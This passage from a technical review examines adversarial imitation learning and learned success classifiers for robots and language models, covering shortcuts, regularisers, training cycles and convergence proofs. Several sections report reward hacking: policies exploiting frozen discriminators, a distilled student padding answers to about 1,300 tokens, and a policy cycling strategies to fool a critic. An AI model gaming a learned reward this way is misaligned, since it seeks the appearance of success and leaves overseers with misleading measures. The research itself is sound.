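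Their own method, TRAIL, trains the discriminator not to use shortcuts, without anyone having to list them. Nothing relevant to the task has happened in the first ten frames of a demonstration or of an attempt by the agent, so any feature that separates these two sets of frames must be a shortcut. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the loss on them, which pushes the discriminator to stop using those features. TRAIL also ends an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed high for ten steps, so that few of the agent's successes end up among the negatives. It reached expert level on four manipulation tasks and scored about 180 with the extra blocks.

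Photographs of finished tasks have no early frames, but Żołna and colleagues got similar results by recording a robot moving at random in both settings. A user could probably get a similar effect by photographing the unfinished scene, with the same camera and lighting, whenever they photograph a success.

Background scenery causes the same problem. *SeMAIL* (2023) trained a simulated running robot to imitate an expert filmed against different video backgrounds. A discriminator that received all the visual information scored the agent near zero, leaving it with almost no useful reward. When the method first separated the task-relevant information, the discriminator scored the agent close to 0.5.

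### When the training statistics look healthy

Discriminator accuracy of 100% is an obvious warning. Accuracy close to 50% is normally a good sign, because in theory training ends there when the policy matches the expert, but *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) describes a case where it was not.

Klask is a table game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other player's goal. Sohm and colleagues trained a GAIL agent on a simulation of it. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy 55 to 60%. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50%, so the agent appeared to be almost indistinguishable from the expert. But it played poorly. It drifted passively towards the centre of the board, and 20% of its games against itself ended with a peg falling into a goal, compared with 16% for behavioural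 cloning. (It did outscore the cloned policy when the two played each other.)

To find out what the discriminator had learned, they took recorded expert moves and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned to associate staying near the ball with the expert. That is sensible, and the reward used to train the expert had included a term for it. But the log-odds fell only from 0.09 to 0.00, which corresponds to a drop in score from 0.52 to 0.50. A learning algorithm may not be able to detect a difference this small among the other variation in the reward.

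Sohm and colleagues warn that the narrow range may not have caused the poor play, because the expert and the agent also differed in the size of their actions. The program limited the expert's commands to 0.2 metres per second, while the agent could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. They point out that the discriminator may have separated the two by action size alone.

The action sizes also make the accuracy figure hard to interpret. A rule that attributed every command above 0.2 metres per second to the agent would have been right almost every time, so an accuracy of 55 to 60% can't mean that the two behaved alike. The training procedure probably limited the discriminator's accuracy. Sohm and colleagues froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's moves exceeded 75%, which would keep the statistics in a range that looks healthy whatever the agent did. The results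 also come from a single trained agent, so they show that this can happen but don't establish how often it does.

The classifier cannot use this shortcut in off-policy VICE, where the policy supplies the actions for both sets, but it can still use shortcuts in the image.

### How the remedies work

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs. Suppose every success example has the mug exactly on the coaster and the policy always leaves it 10 centimetres away. An optimal discriminator scores the policy's state at 0, and the data don't determine its score at 9 centimetres. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the positions in both sets, the sets overlap. The optimal score is then 0.38 at 10 centimetres and 0.40 at 9 centimetres, so moving the mug closer increases the reward.

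Most other remedies also stop the discriminator from becoming certain, either by limiting the network or by making its task harder:

- A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the slope of the discriminator's output departs from a target, usually 1. The score then can't jump from 0 to 1 over a short distance.
- Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch any input. No layer can then magnify differences between inputs, which limits the slope everywhere, not only where the program checks it.
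- Mixup trains on blends. A blend of 70% success example and 30% policy state gets the label 0.7, so the network learns intermediate scores for the region between the two sets.
- An information bottleneck passes each input through a noisy, compressed code and limits how much the code can reveal about the input. Examples and policy states then get overlapping codes.
- Data augmentation changes the brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation of the images at random. This makes those properties useless as shortcuts and makes individual examples harder to memorise.
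- A slower discriminator has a lower learning rate or gets fewer updates, so the policy has time to move before the discriminator becomes certain.

Limiting the slope of the classifier's log-odds sets a minimum score for the policy's states. Suppose the log-odds can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs, and the policy's states are 3 units from a success that scores 0.82. The log-odds of that success are 1.5, so the policy's states must have log-odds of at least −1.5, which is a score of 0.18. However, the distance between inputs can differ from the distance the robot has to travel, so a smooth score can still lead the robot to the wrong side of a wall.

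These general methods do little about shortcuts that resemble the task. A discriminator must detect where the red block is, and a network that can do this can also detect the other two blocks. Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. They also argue that strong regularisation can worsen results when the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. Data augmentation was necessary but not sufficient. With the extra blocks, it raised TRAIL's score from about 10 to 180, but GAIL's only from about 5 to 30.

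### A comparison of 500,000 agents

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, concluded that off-policy adversarial imitation can't learn anything unless the slope of the reward is limited. In their experiments, it performed poorly without a gradient penalty, which limits that slope. But they compared the methods with a single set of training parameters, so the methods without a penalty may have performed poorly because those parameters didn't suit them.

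Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, avoided this problem by varying more than 50 design choices at once. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five tasks had a robot walk or run, and the rest had a robotic hand align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The demonstrations came from a trained agent for eight tasks and from people for the other two. For each regulariser, they drew the other settings at random and reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly the best result a user could expect from 13 random configurations.

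Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse, and about as good as each other. Orsini and colleagues found this surprising because they had not seen dropout (switching off parts of the network at random) or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before. Both needed unusually strong settings. The best dropout rates were 50% for the inputs and 75% for the hidden units, and the best weight decay was far stronger than in ordinary supervised learning.

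Regularisation helped mainly on the harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid or the robotic hand. Agents did very well without it on the four easiest tasks, including those with robots that Blondé and colleagues had used. A gradient penalty is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes good results depend less on the other settings.

The learning rate explains part of this. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy (10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴). The same was true of two methods that change only the loss, including Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled loss. Methods that act inside the network, such as spectral normalisation, worked across a wide range of rates. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate acts as a regulariser when nothing else does.

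The results on tasks with human demonstrations are the most relevant to success classifiers. These tasks benefited more from regularisation and worked better with smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that a network overfits people's quirks more easily than an artificial agent's. They were also the only tasks on which spectral normalisation was not among the best methods, and Xu and Denil's loss did better on them. That fits the idea that wrong labels and overfitting make each other worse, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

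Orsini and colleagues tested the AIRL discriminator that VICE adopted. They found that building in the action probability significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic, which off-policy VICE also uses. VICE chooses the actions for its success examples differently, so the result may not carry over, but this part of the design could still hurt performance.

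The study's discriminators received numerical measurements, so the experiments could not test whether discriminators exploit shortcuts in images. The study also measured success only by the agents' true reward, so its results don't show whether a regulariser reduced false positives or merely kept the discriminator's reward from going flat.

### What has changed since 2021

Later experiments support some of these findings but not a fixed ranking. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) informally reports that spectral normalisation appeared to make training more stable and improve performance. Chirra and colleagues found the opposite on three simple video games. They tested the 2021 study's regulariser settings with GAIL's reward and with the new formula from their automated search. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores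 1.

| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | Formula from the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |

With GAIL's reward, spectral normalisation was by far the worst regulariser, and using none was best. With the other formula, spectral normalisation did no harm. Both formulas start from the same discriminator output, so the right amount of smoothing depends on how that output is converted into a reward. Chirra and colleagues found that GAIL's formula still gives a noticeable reward for nearly random behaviour, while theirs gives almost none. Smoothing pulls scores towards the middle, which may make this problem worse for GAIL.

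Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analysed an algorithm that penalises large rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. They proved an upper bound on its error proportional to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of demonstrations. This error is the gap under the regularised objective, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the policy does the original task well.

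*DecompGAIL* (2025), a method for simulating traffic, shows that smoothing a discriminator can make results worse. A gradient penalty modestly improved an older GAIL method, but irrelevant interactions between other cars still distorted its discriminator's scores. *DecompGAIL* removes those interactions from the discriminator's input, and adding a gradient penalty to it made the traffic less realistic overall. Whether a car collides or leaves the road depends on sharp boundaries. A car that misses another by a few centimetres is in almost the same position as one that hits it, so a smooth discriminator has to give the two similar scores.

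In many robot tasks, a near miss looks almost the same as success, as when a memory module stops a millimetre short of full insertion. Smoothing makes the classifier's score rise gradually as the module approaches the slot, which gives the policy a signal to follow. But it also raises the score of the near miss, the false positive the policy is most likely to reach.

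## Cycling, forgetting and policies that settle on one kind of success

Even a well-smoothed classifier may never settle, because each round of retraining changes the reward that the policy learns from. Ordinary training has a fixed loss, so small steps that reduce it eventually reach a low point. In the retraining loop, the policy takes a step that would raise its reward under the current classifier, and the classifier then changes in response. Each can keep improving against the other without getting closer to a solution.

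*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with data that take only two values, which here can be two slots on a bookshelf. Suppose 75% of the success examples show the book in the left slot and 25% in the right, and the policy always uses the left. The optimal discriminator scores the left slot at 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 0.43 and the right slot at 1, so the policy's best response is always to use the right slot. The next discriminator scores the right slot at 0.2 and the left at 1, so the policy switches back. The switching continues forever, even though the policy and the discriminator each respond optimally in every round.

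### The one-parameter example

Real training takes small steps instead of jumping to the best response, but it can still go in circles. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) demonstrates this with a generator and a discriminator that have one parameter each. The generator outputs a single number θ, and every training example is 0. The discriminator outputs ψx for a number x, and here a high output means that x looks generated.

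In terms of the mug, θ is how far to the right of the coaster the policy leaves it, and ψ is how strongly the classifier penalises positions to the right. In the linear form of the example, the policy tries to lower ψθ and the classifier tries to raise it. If both update at the same time with step size h, then

θ ← θ − hψ and ψ ← ψ + hθ.

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the mug is on the coaster and the classifier scores both sides equally. Suppose the mug starts on the right with ψ = 0. The slope ψ grows while the mug is on the right, which pushes the policy to the left. The slope is steepest when the mug reaches the coaster, so the policy overshoots. The slope then falls until it turns negative and pushes the policy back to the right, where it overshoots the coaster again.

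Squaring the new values and adding them gives

(θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²),

because the cross terms cancel. The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) at every step, wherever training starts. With h = 0.1, it is about 1.64 times larger after 100 steps, by which time the pair has gone round the equilibrium about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the growth but can't reverse it, and infinitely small steps produce a perfect circle.

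The retraining loop alternates between updating the policy and updating the classifier. Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates keep this example in a stable cycle, with no sign of convergence.

### Terms that stop the cycling

The example cycles because nothing flattens the classifier when the mug is on the coaster. A gradient penalty can do this by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the classifier's objective, which changes its update to

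ψ ← (1 − hγ)ψ + hθ.

With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks to roughly 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. With simultaneous updates, the penalty strength γ has to be larger than the step size h in this example.

The penalty must also pull the classifier's slope towards zero, because a classifier that still has a slope at the equilibrium keeps pushing the policy away from it. Mescheder and colleagues found that the common version, which pulls the slope towards 1, does not make the example converge.

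Adding random noise to the positions doesn't help in the linear form, because the noise averages out of ψx. It does help with the usual logistic loss, because a steep classifier gets some of the noisy positions badly wrong, and the loss penalises those errors heavily enough to make a flatter slope better.

### How a classifier forgets

Cycling in a larger network also involves forgetting. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained a GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator produced points in one small region at a time and moved around the circle indefinitely. After 3,500 updates, the discriminator classified as real the points that the generator had been producing at update 3,000.

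They then tracked the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of old generated images of handwritten digits. Between updates 10,000 and 200,000, an ordinary discriminator's scores for the same image varied at random. When a gradient penalty pulled its slope towards zero, the scores consistently stayed below 0.5.

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that each new version of the generator is effectively a new task for the discriminator. If training uses only the latest samples, nothing in the loss preserves what the discriminator learned about earlier ones.

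The 2018 version of VICE has this weakness, because its negatives come only from the latest round. Suppose the policy has learned to hold the mug just above the coaster. Training on the success examples also raises the score of this fake, because the images are similar. As a rough model, we can treat the resemblance as if 1% of the success examples showed the fake. The optimal-discriminator formula then gives these scores:

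| Situation | Share of negatives showing the fake | Score of the fake |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is exploiting the fake | 30% | 0.03 |
| The policy has left, and a tenth of the stored negatives date from that time | 3% | 0.25 |
| The policy has left, and a hundredth of the stored negatives date from that time | 0.3% | 0.77 |
| The policy has left, and only the latest rollouts serve as negatives | 0% | 1 |

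If the policy has moved on to real successes and spends half its time there, the same formula gives them a score of only 0.66. The abandoned fake now scores higher, so the policy would raise its score by returning to it. A real network takes time to drift this far and may never do so, but retraining on the latest rollouts does nothing to prevent the drift.

### What a replay buffer changes

With a replay buffer, the classifier compares the success examples with an average over past policies, so old false positives keep a lower score. The table shows that this effect weakens as other experience fills the buffer, and it ends when the buffer deletes the last of those states. (A reservoir buffer, which some language-model methods use, keeps a random sample of everything seen so far.)

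Thanh-Tung and Tran tested the idea on the one-parameter example, with a small neural network as the discriminator. When they trained it only on the current generated point, its score kept rising away from that point, even past the real data. Points the generator had produced earlier, on the other side of the real data, therefore scored highly again. Adding one of those old points to the training set made the score peak at the correct position, and training became much steadier.

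The classifier must be flexible enough to form such a peak. In the linear example, averaging over past positions only delays the classifier's response, which makes the swings grow faster.

Ge and colleagues extended the idea with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. In the two-slot example, each new policy still switches between the slots, but the average of all the policies approaches the correct split of 75% and 25%. They proved that the average generator converges to the data distribution if both networks have enough capacity and find exact best responses.

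This proof doesn't cover off-policy VICE. Fictitious play also trains the generator against all past discriminators, whereas the policy in VICE learns only from the latest classifier. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies, so using it on a robot would require saving every policy, including those that exploited a false positive, and picking one at random for each attempt.

Another drawback of a buffer in the retraining loop is that it can hold mislabelled examples. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier image-generation method that fills half of each training batch with old generated images, on the grounds that a generated image is always fake. A robot's old states can include real successes, however, and the buffer keeps these labelled as failures. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless found that the largest buffers of negatives worked best in their comparison of adversarial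 imitation methods.

Liang and colleagues reduce forgetting without storing old samples, by penalising changes to the weights that were most important for recognising earlier generated images. They gradually relax the penalty because the earliest discriminators were poor. In the retraining loop, the same penalty would preserve the effects of wrong labels along with those of correct ones.

Thanh-Tung and Tran instead gave the real examples ten times the weight of the generated ones. Over ten runs on a set of small photographs, this raised the average Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, from 2.05 to 3.38 and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.91 to 0.08. In the mug example, the same weighting would raise a goal's score from 0.50 to 0.91 when the policy always reaches that goal. But it would also raise the fake's score from 0.03 to 0.25 while the policy was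 exploiting the fake.

### One slot or all of them

A policy shows mode collapse if it achieves only one or a few of the kinds of success in its examples. A policy for Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task would do this if it always used the same slot.

Whether training tolerates this depends on the divergence it minimises. Suppose the examples show three slots equally often. One policy always uses the left slot and never fails. Another uses all three equally, but in 10% of attempts it leaves the book on the edge of the shelf, which no example shows. Lower values are better:

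| Policy | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left slot only | 1.10 | 0.32 | Infinite |
| All three slots, with 10% failures | Infinite | 0.04 | 0.11 |

In theory, maximising the log-odds reward minimises reverse KL, which is lower for the policy that uses only the left slot. Reverse KL averages over the states the policy visits, so unused slots add little to it, while visiting a state missing from the examples increases it greatly. Forward KL averages over the examples, so it is infinite if the policy never uses one of the slots. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, is finite for both policies but much lower for the one that uses all three slots.

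However, the reward can push the policy away from reducing the divergence it is meant to minimise. Chirra and colleagues list the reward for forward KL as −ℓ · exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the log density ratio. If the policy tries a neglected slot in 1% of its attempts, the ratio is 33 and the reward for that slot is about −117. The learning algorithm then discourages the policy from using the slot, even though using it more would reduce the divergence. This reward performed poorly on both their sets of tasks, probably because its large penalties destabilised training.

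The log-odds reward at the neglected slot would be 3.5, higher than at the slot the policy normally uses. With an ideal classifier, mode collapse can therefore persist only if the policy rarely tries the other slots or if it keeps switching completely from one slot to another. Thanh-Tung and Tran observed such switching with the eight clusters. The generated points were so close together that the discriminator pushed them all in the same direction, and they moved together without spreading out.

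Using only one slot can be the right choice. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time with the nearest slot, 70% with the middle one and 60% with the farthest. Always choosing the nearest gives a 95% success rate, while using all three equally gives 75%, so always choosing the nearest is better if the only goal is to get the book on the shelf. The retraining loop discourages the policy from doing so, because the nearest slot's score falls as the policy uses it more.

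Filling the policy's usual slot can distinguish a sensible preference from mode collapse. A policy that then uses another slot has learned the whole task and was only choosing the easiest option. If it keeps trying the full slot, the next step is to check how the classifier scores real successes in the other slots. Low scores would mean that the reward had taught the policy to ignore those slots.

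### A reward formula found by search

Some recent work tries to stabilise training by changing how the discriminator's output becomes a reward, a step called reward assignment. The automated search by Chirra and colleagues, which used the language model GPT-4.1-mini, had four steps:

1. It started with four existing formulas, including those of GAIL and AIRL.
2. The language model received pairs of formulas with their results and wrote new ones that combined their strengths.
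3. Each new formula trained a policy on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders.
4. The search kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert, and repeated the process from the second step.

The program tested 200 formulas in three hours. The best was

r(x) = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the discriminator's log-odds and sigmoid(x) is its ordinary output D. On Space Invaders, this brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL, the best existing method, and gave 12.5% higher normalised scores.

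The new reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.25 at log-odds of 0 and 0.002 at log-odds of −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random play. GAIL's rewards at those points are 0.69 and 0.13. Chirra and colleagues believe that rewarding nearly random play makes GAIL's signal noisier. In one task, their formula led to more decisive policies, similar to those of an agent trained on the true reward.

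They also tested it on five simulated robot tasks, using ten demonstrations per task and 16 training runs. It had the highest average score, although AIRL's median was slightly higher. A second search on Space Invaders produced similar curves, and the same formula was among the five best in a search on another game.

The formula doesn't correspond to a known divergence, so there is no theoretical guarantee that training with it converges. It is also never negative, so like GAIL's reward it can favour policies that prolong an attempt. The robot tasks would not reveal this problem because they had a fixed length, and the games would not reveal it if staying alive is useful in them.

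The new formula also leaves the classifier's errors in place. In the mug example, the reward for success still falls from 0.90 to 0.53 and then 0.25 as the share of time the policy spends at the goal rises from 10% to 50% and then 100%. If the classifier forgets a false positive and scores it near 1 again, the formula gives it a reward near 1.

### Convergence guarantees and their assumptions

Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties pulling the discriminator's slope towards zero also work beyond the one-parameter example. Their theorem requires training to start close to an equilibrium and take small enough steps. It also assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from that setting.

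The retraining loop violates the assumption that the policy can reproduce the data, because no policy can match examples that show only the goal. An untrained policy is also unlikely to start near an equilibrium, and it is hard to check which departures from equilibrium a deep network can detect.

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) treats training as a moving physical system and adds friction to both networks' updates. This stopped the cycling in the one-parameter example, and the generator covered all eight clusters in another test. On the same kind of small photographs that Thanh-Tung and Tran used, it lowered a standard measure of error from 3.37 to 2.91 and reduced that measure's fluctuation on the last day of training from 0.24 to 0.02.

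Their proof shows that the parameters' speed falls to zero near an equilibrium if the friction is strong enough relative to the curvature of the loss. This alone doesn't prove that the parameters reach the equilibrium, because a system with friction can come to rest somewhere else. The proof also treats training as continuous, and they leave the discrete steps of real training for future work.

For imitation learning, Zhou and colleagues rely on penalties on both the reward and the policy to prove their error bound. The reward penalty limits how strongly the reward function responds to errors in limited data. The guarantee needs three main assumptions:

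- The set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This is true of weighted sums of fixed features, but generally not of a neural network of fixed size.
- The functions that estimate future reward satisfy Bellman completeness. After a one-step update towards any reward in the set, the exact result must still be a function that the model can represent. This is practically impossible to verify for a deep network.
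- The sets of functions have limited complexity. A large network can be so complex that the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

The algorithm also has to solve its regression problems exactly, which deep-network training doesn't guarantee. Even when all the conditions hold, the result applies to a mixture that picks one of the trained policies at random for each attempt, so the individual policies could still cycle.

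*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies a similar game in which a policy exploits errors in a learned simulator. The simulator is trained to minimise the largest gap, over all policies, between the reward it predicts and the reward in the real environment. The method trains a policy to visit the states where the simulator's predictions are worst, then adds real data from those states.

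They prove that this data-collection process converges under suitable conditions. Adding a KL term gives the game a unique equilibrium if the payoff is convex for one player and concave for the other, which it generally isn't with deep networks. Their bounds on the simulator's error also require the training data to cover the states that relevant policies visit. In continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

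The simulator's corrections are reliable because they come from what actually happened in the states where it was wrong. The retraining loop labels the policy's states as negative examples without checking whether they are successes, and proving that the loop converges would not make those labels correct.

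## Language models trained against a discriminator of expert and model answers

Researchers also use the retraining loop to train language models. Expert answers to a set of prompts replace the success examples, and the model's current answers to the same prompts serve as the negative examples. A discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the model receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its answer as an expert's.

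Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced an early form of this training, self-play fine-tuning, in 2024. In each round, the current model answers prompts that already have a human answer. Training then raises the probability of the human answers relative to the model's own. The model's probabilities take the place of a separate discriminator. An answer counts as human-like if the new version of the model gives it a higher probability than the old version did.

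### How answers differ from success states

A robot's success examples show only the end of the task, so no policy can match them. Expert answers avoid this difficulty because a language model starts from the same prompt as the expert and can in principle give the same answers.

The discriminator also starts with far more knowledge. It is usually a copy of the same language model with a scoring layer on top, so it can already process an answer and often detect whether the answer makes sense.

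A discriminator can just as easily detect style. Length, layout and stock phrases often distinguish a model's answers from an expert's, so the discriminator can rely on them. A robot can't change the lighting in its camera image, but a language model can change its style, and so earn reward by copying the expert's manner without getting better at the task. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such copying by training a discriminator to recognise the reasoning style of Google's Gemini and using it to train another model. Human experts could tell the two styles apart 82.3% of the time without this training and 55.9% of the time with it, where guessing would give 50%.

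In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can often check whether an answer is correct without using the discriminator. Researchers can then measure how often wrong answers receive a high reward, which the VICE experiments did not do.

### Frozen and retrained discriminators

The clearest test of a frozen discriminator comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only the text of its answers to 200,000 prompts. Their discriminator gives each answer a score D and trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss

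−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the teacher's answer outscores the student's.

For the frozen version, they first fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers. They then trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two passes through the data, froze it, and used its score as the reward. After about 300 updates, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), while the teacher's answers averaged about 330. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, answer length stayed stable.

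This is a fairer comparison than the one in the original VICE experiments, where the frozen classifier's negatives came from a random policy. Here, the negatives came from the same student that later exploited the discriminator. But they came from only one version of that student, so a frozen discriminator trained on a wider range of outputs might have been harder to exploit.

Answer length is also a rough measure of exploitation. On the main test set, the answers of the three retrained students based on Qwen2.5 averaged 414 to 439 tokens, about a quarter to a third longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of each student to use partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. Another language model judged most of the results, so a style change that raised both its scores and the discriminator's would have counted as an improvement.

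The discriminator needs a head start, but not too large a one. When Ye and colleagues skipped its initial training, the student did no better than one fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. A discriminator larger than the student also gave worse results than one of equal size. (*TAD*, a 2026 method that applies the same idea to robot policies, has no separate warm-up for its discriminator, according to *TAD* (2026).)

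A frozen discriminator did less damage when the model also earned a reward for correct final answers. Liu and colleagues divided mathematical reasoning into short passages and had a discriminator judge whether each was sound. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the model scored 56.3% with the correct-answer reward alone, 58.6% with a frozen discriminator added and 61.3% with a retrained one. The gain from retraining amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems, though each score is an average over 30 attempts. The correct-answer reward probably limited how much the model could gain by exploiting the frozen discriminator.

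### A critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use the loop to teach reasoning without a verifier. In their method, RARO, the policy reasons before answering, and the critic reasons before deciding which answer came from the expert.

They derive the loop from ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Making the expert's answer as likely as possible is impractical for a reasoning model, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. They instead look for a reward r under which the best policy makes the expert's answers likely, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. The gradient for improving this reward is

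(1/β) · (E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r]).

Each update therefore raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's answers, as in VICE.

In the simplest version, the critic labels one answer at a time. As the policy approaches the expert, even the best critic can only guess, so the policy's reward becomes a coin toss. RARO therefore gives the critic both answers to a question and lets it declare a tie. The rewards on the two mathematical tasks were:

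| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

With these values, the critic should output a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. A policy that matches the expert then receives a constant reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. In training, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70% after roughly 150 updates.

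One round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, and its verdict determines the policy's reward.
3. The critic practises on a separate batch of pairs. Half contain the policy's latest answers and half come from a replay buffer of all its earlier ones.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes outputs more likely if they earned more than the average for the same prompt. One network plays both roles, so a single update trains the policy and the critic.

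Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematical problems with known answers. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the human one. The baselines without a verifier included fine-tuning on the expert's answers, preference training that favours the expert's answer over the model's, and rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable.

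| Task | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the human poem | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None available |

RARO came close to the verifier on Countdown but was well behind it on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding one.

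The DeepMath result also depends on a kind of answer check. The expert's answer is only the final result, without the reasoning, so the critic compares the policy's result directly with the correct one. If the two are identical, the critic can't use style to tell them apart, and a tie is the natural output. But a match gets a reward of only 0.6, while a wrong answer that the critic labels as the expert's gets 1. If the critic never labels wrong answers as ties, they get a higher average reward than matches once it mislabels more than 60% of them as the expert's.

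When Cai and colleagues removed the replay buffer, the policy learned to fool the critic. It cycled through a fixed set of strategies, apparently returning to each one once the critic no longer detected it. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 updates, and eventually the critic output a tie every time, which stopped the policy from learning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same accuracy as fine-tuning on the expert answers. They removed five components in turn, and removing the replay buffer caused the largest drop.

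Removing the critic's reasoning reduced accuracy to 35.9%, because the critic again declared only ties. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic was shown one answer at a time. None of the five tests froze the critic, so they show that keeping old exploits in the buffer helps, but not how much retraining adds. Even with the buffer, the rewards oscillated on poetry, where style matters more and there is no exact answer.

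The final critic could still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick one in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. An ideal discriminator at equilibrium would be useless for this because it would score every answer at 0.5.

### Agreement with the expert as a label

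Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert reasoning positive and all model reasoning negative teaches the critic to recognise style. Their method, R-AIRL, sorts the model's attempts by their final answers:

- The positives are the expert's reasoning and any attempt by the model that reaches the expert's answer.
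- The negatives are the model's other attempts and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning.

For school arithmetic problems, the corruption changes a plus to a minus, alters a number, or swaps the final answer with an intermediate result. For other subjects, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. Both sets now contain the model's writing and reasoning in the expert's style, so style alone no longer separates them.

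The new labels also keep the model's successful attempts out of the negative examples. They are not perfect, because an attempt can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or make one slip at the end of a sound argument. But they use evidence about each attempt, whereas the ordinary loop labels every attempt a failure.

An experiment measured the effect of the labels using a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table's ranking column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

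| Critic's training labels | Model's accuracy | Ranking | Correlation of reward with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert against all model | 31% | 62% | 0.18 |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 77% | 0.47 |
| Answer agreement and all corruptions | 56% | 85% | 0.54 |

Answer agreement accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. The corruptions made the critic better at ranking attempts but didn't make the trained model more accurate. They did reduce the correlation between the reward and formatting, from 0.28 with the original labels to 0.11.

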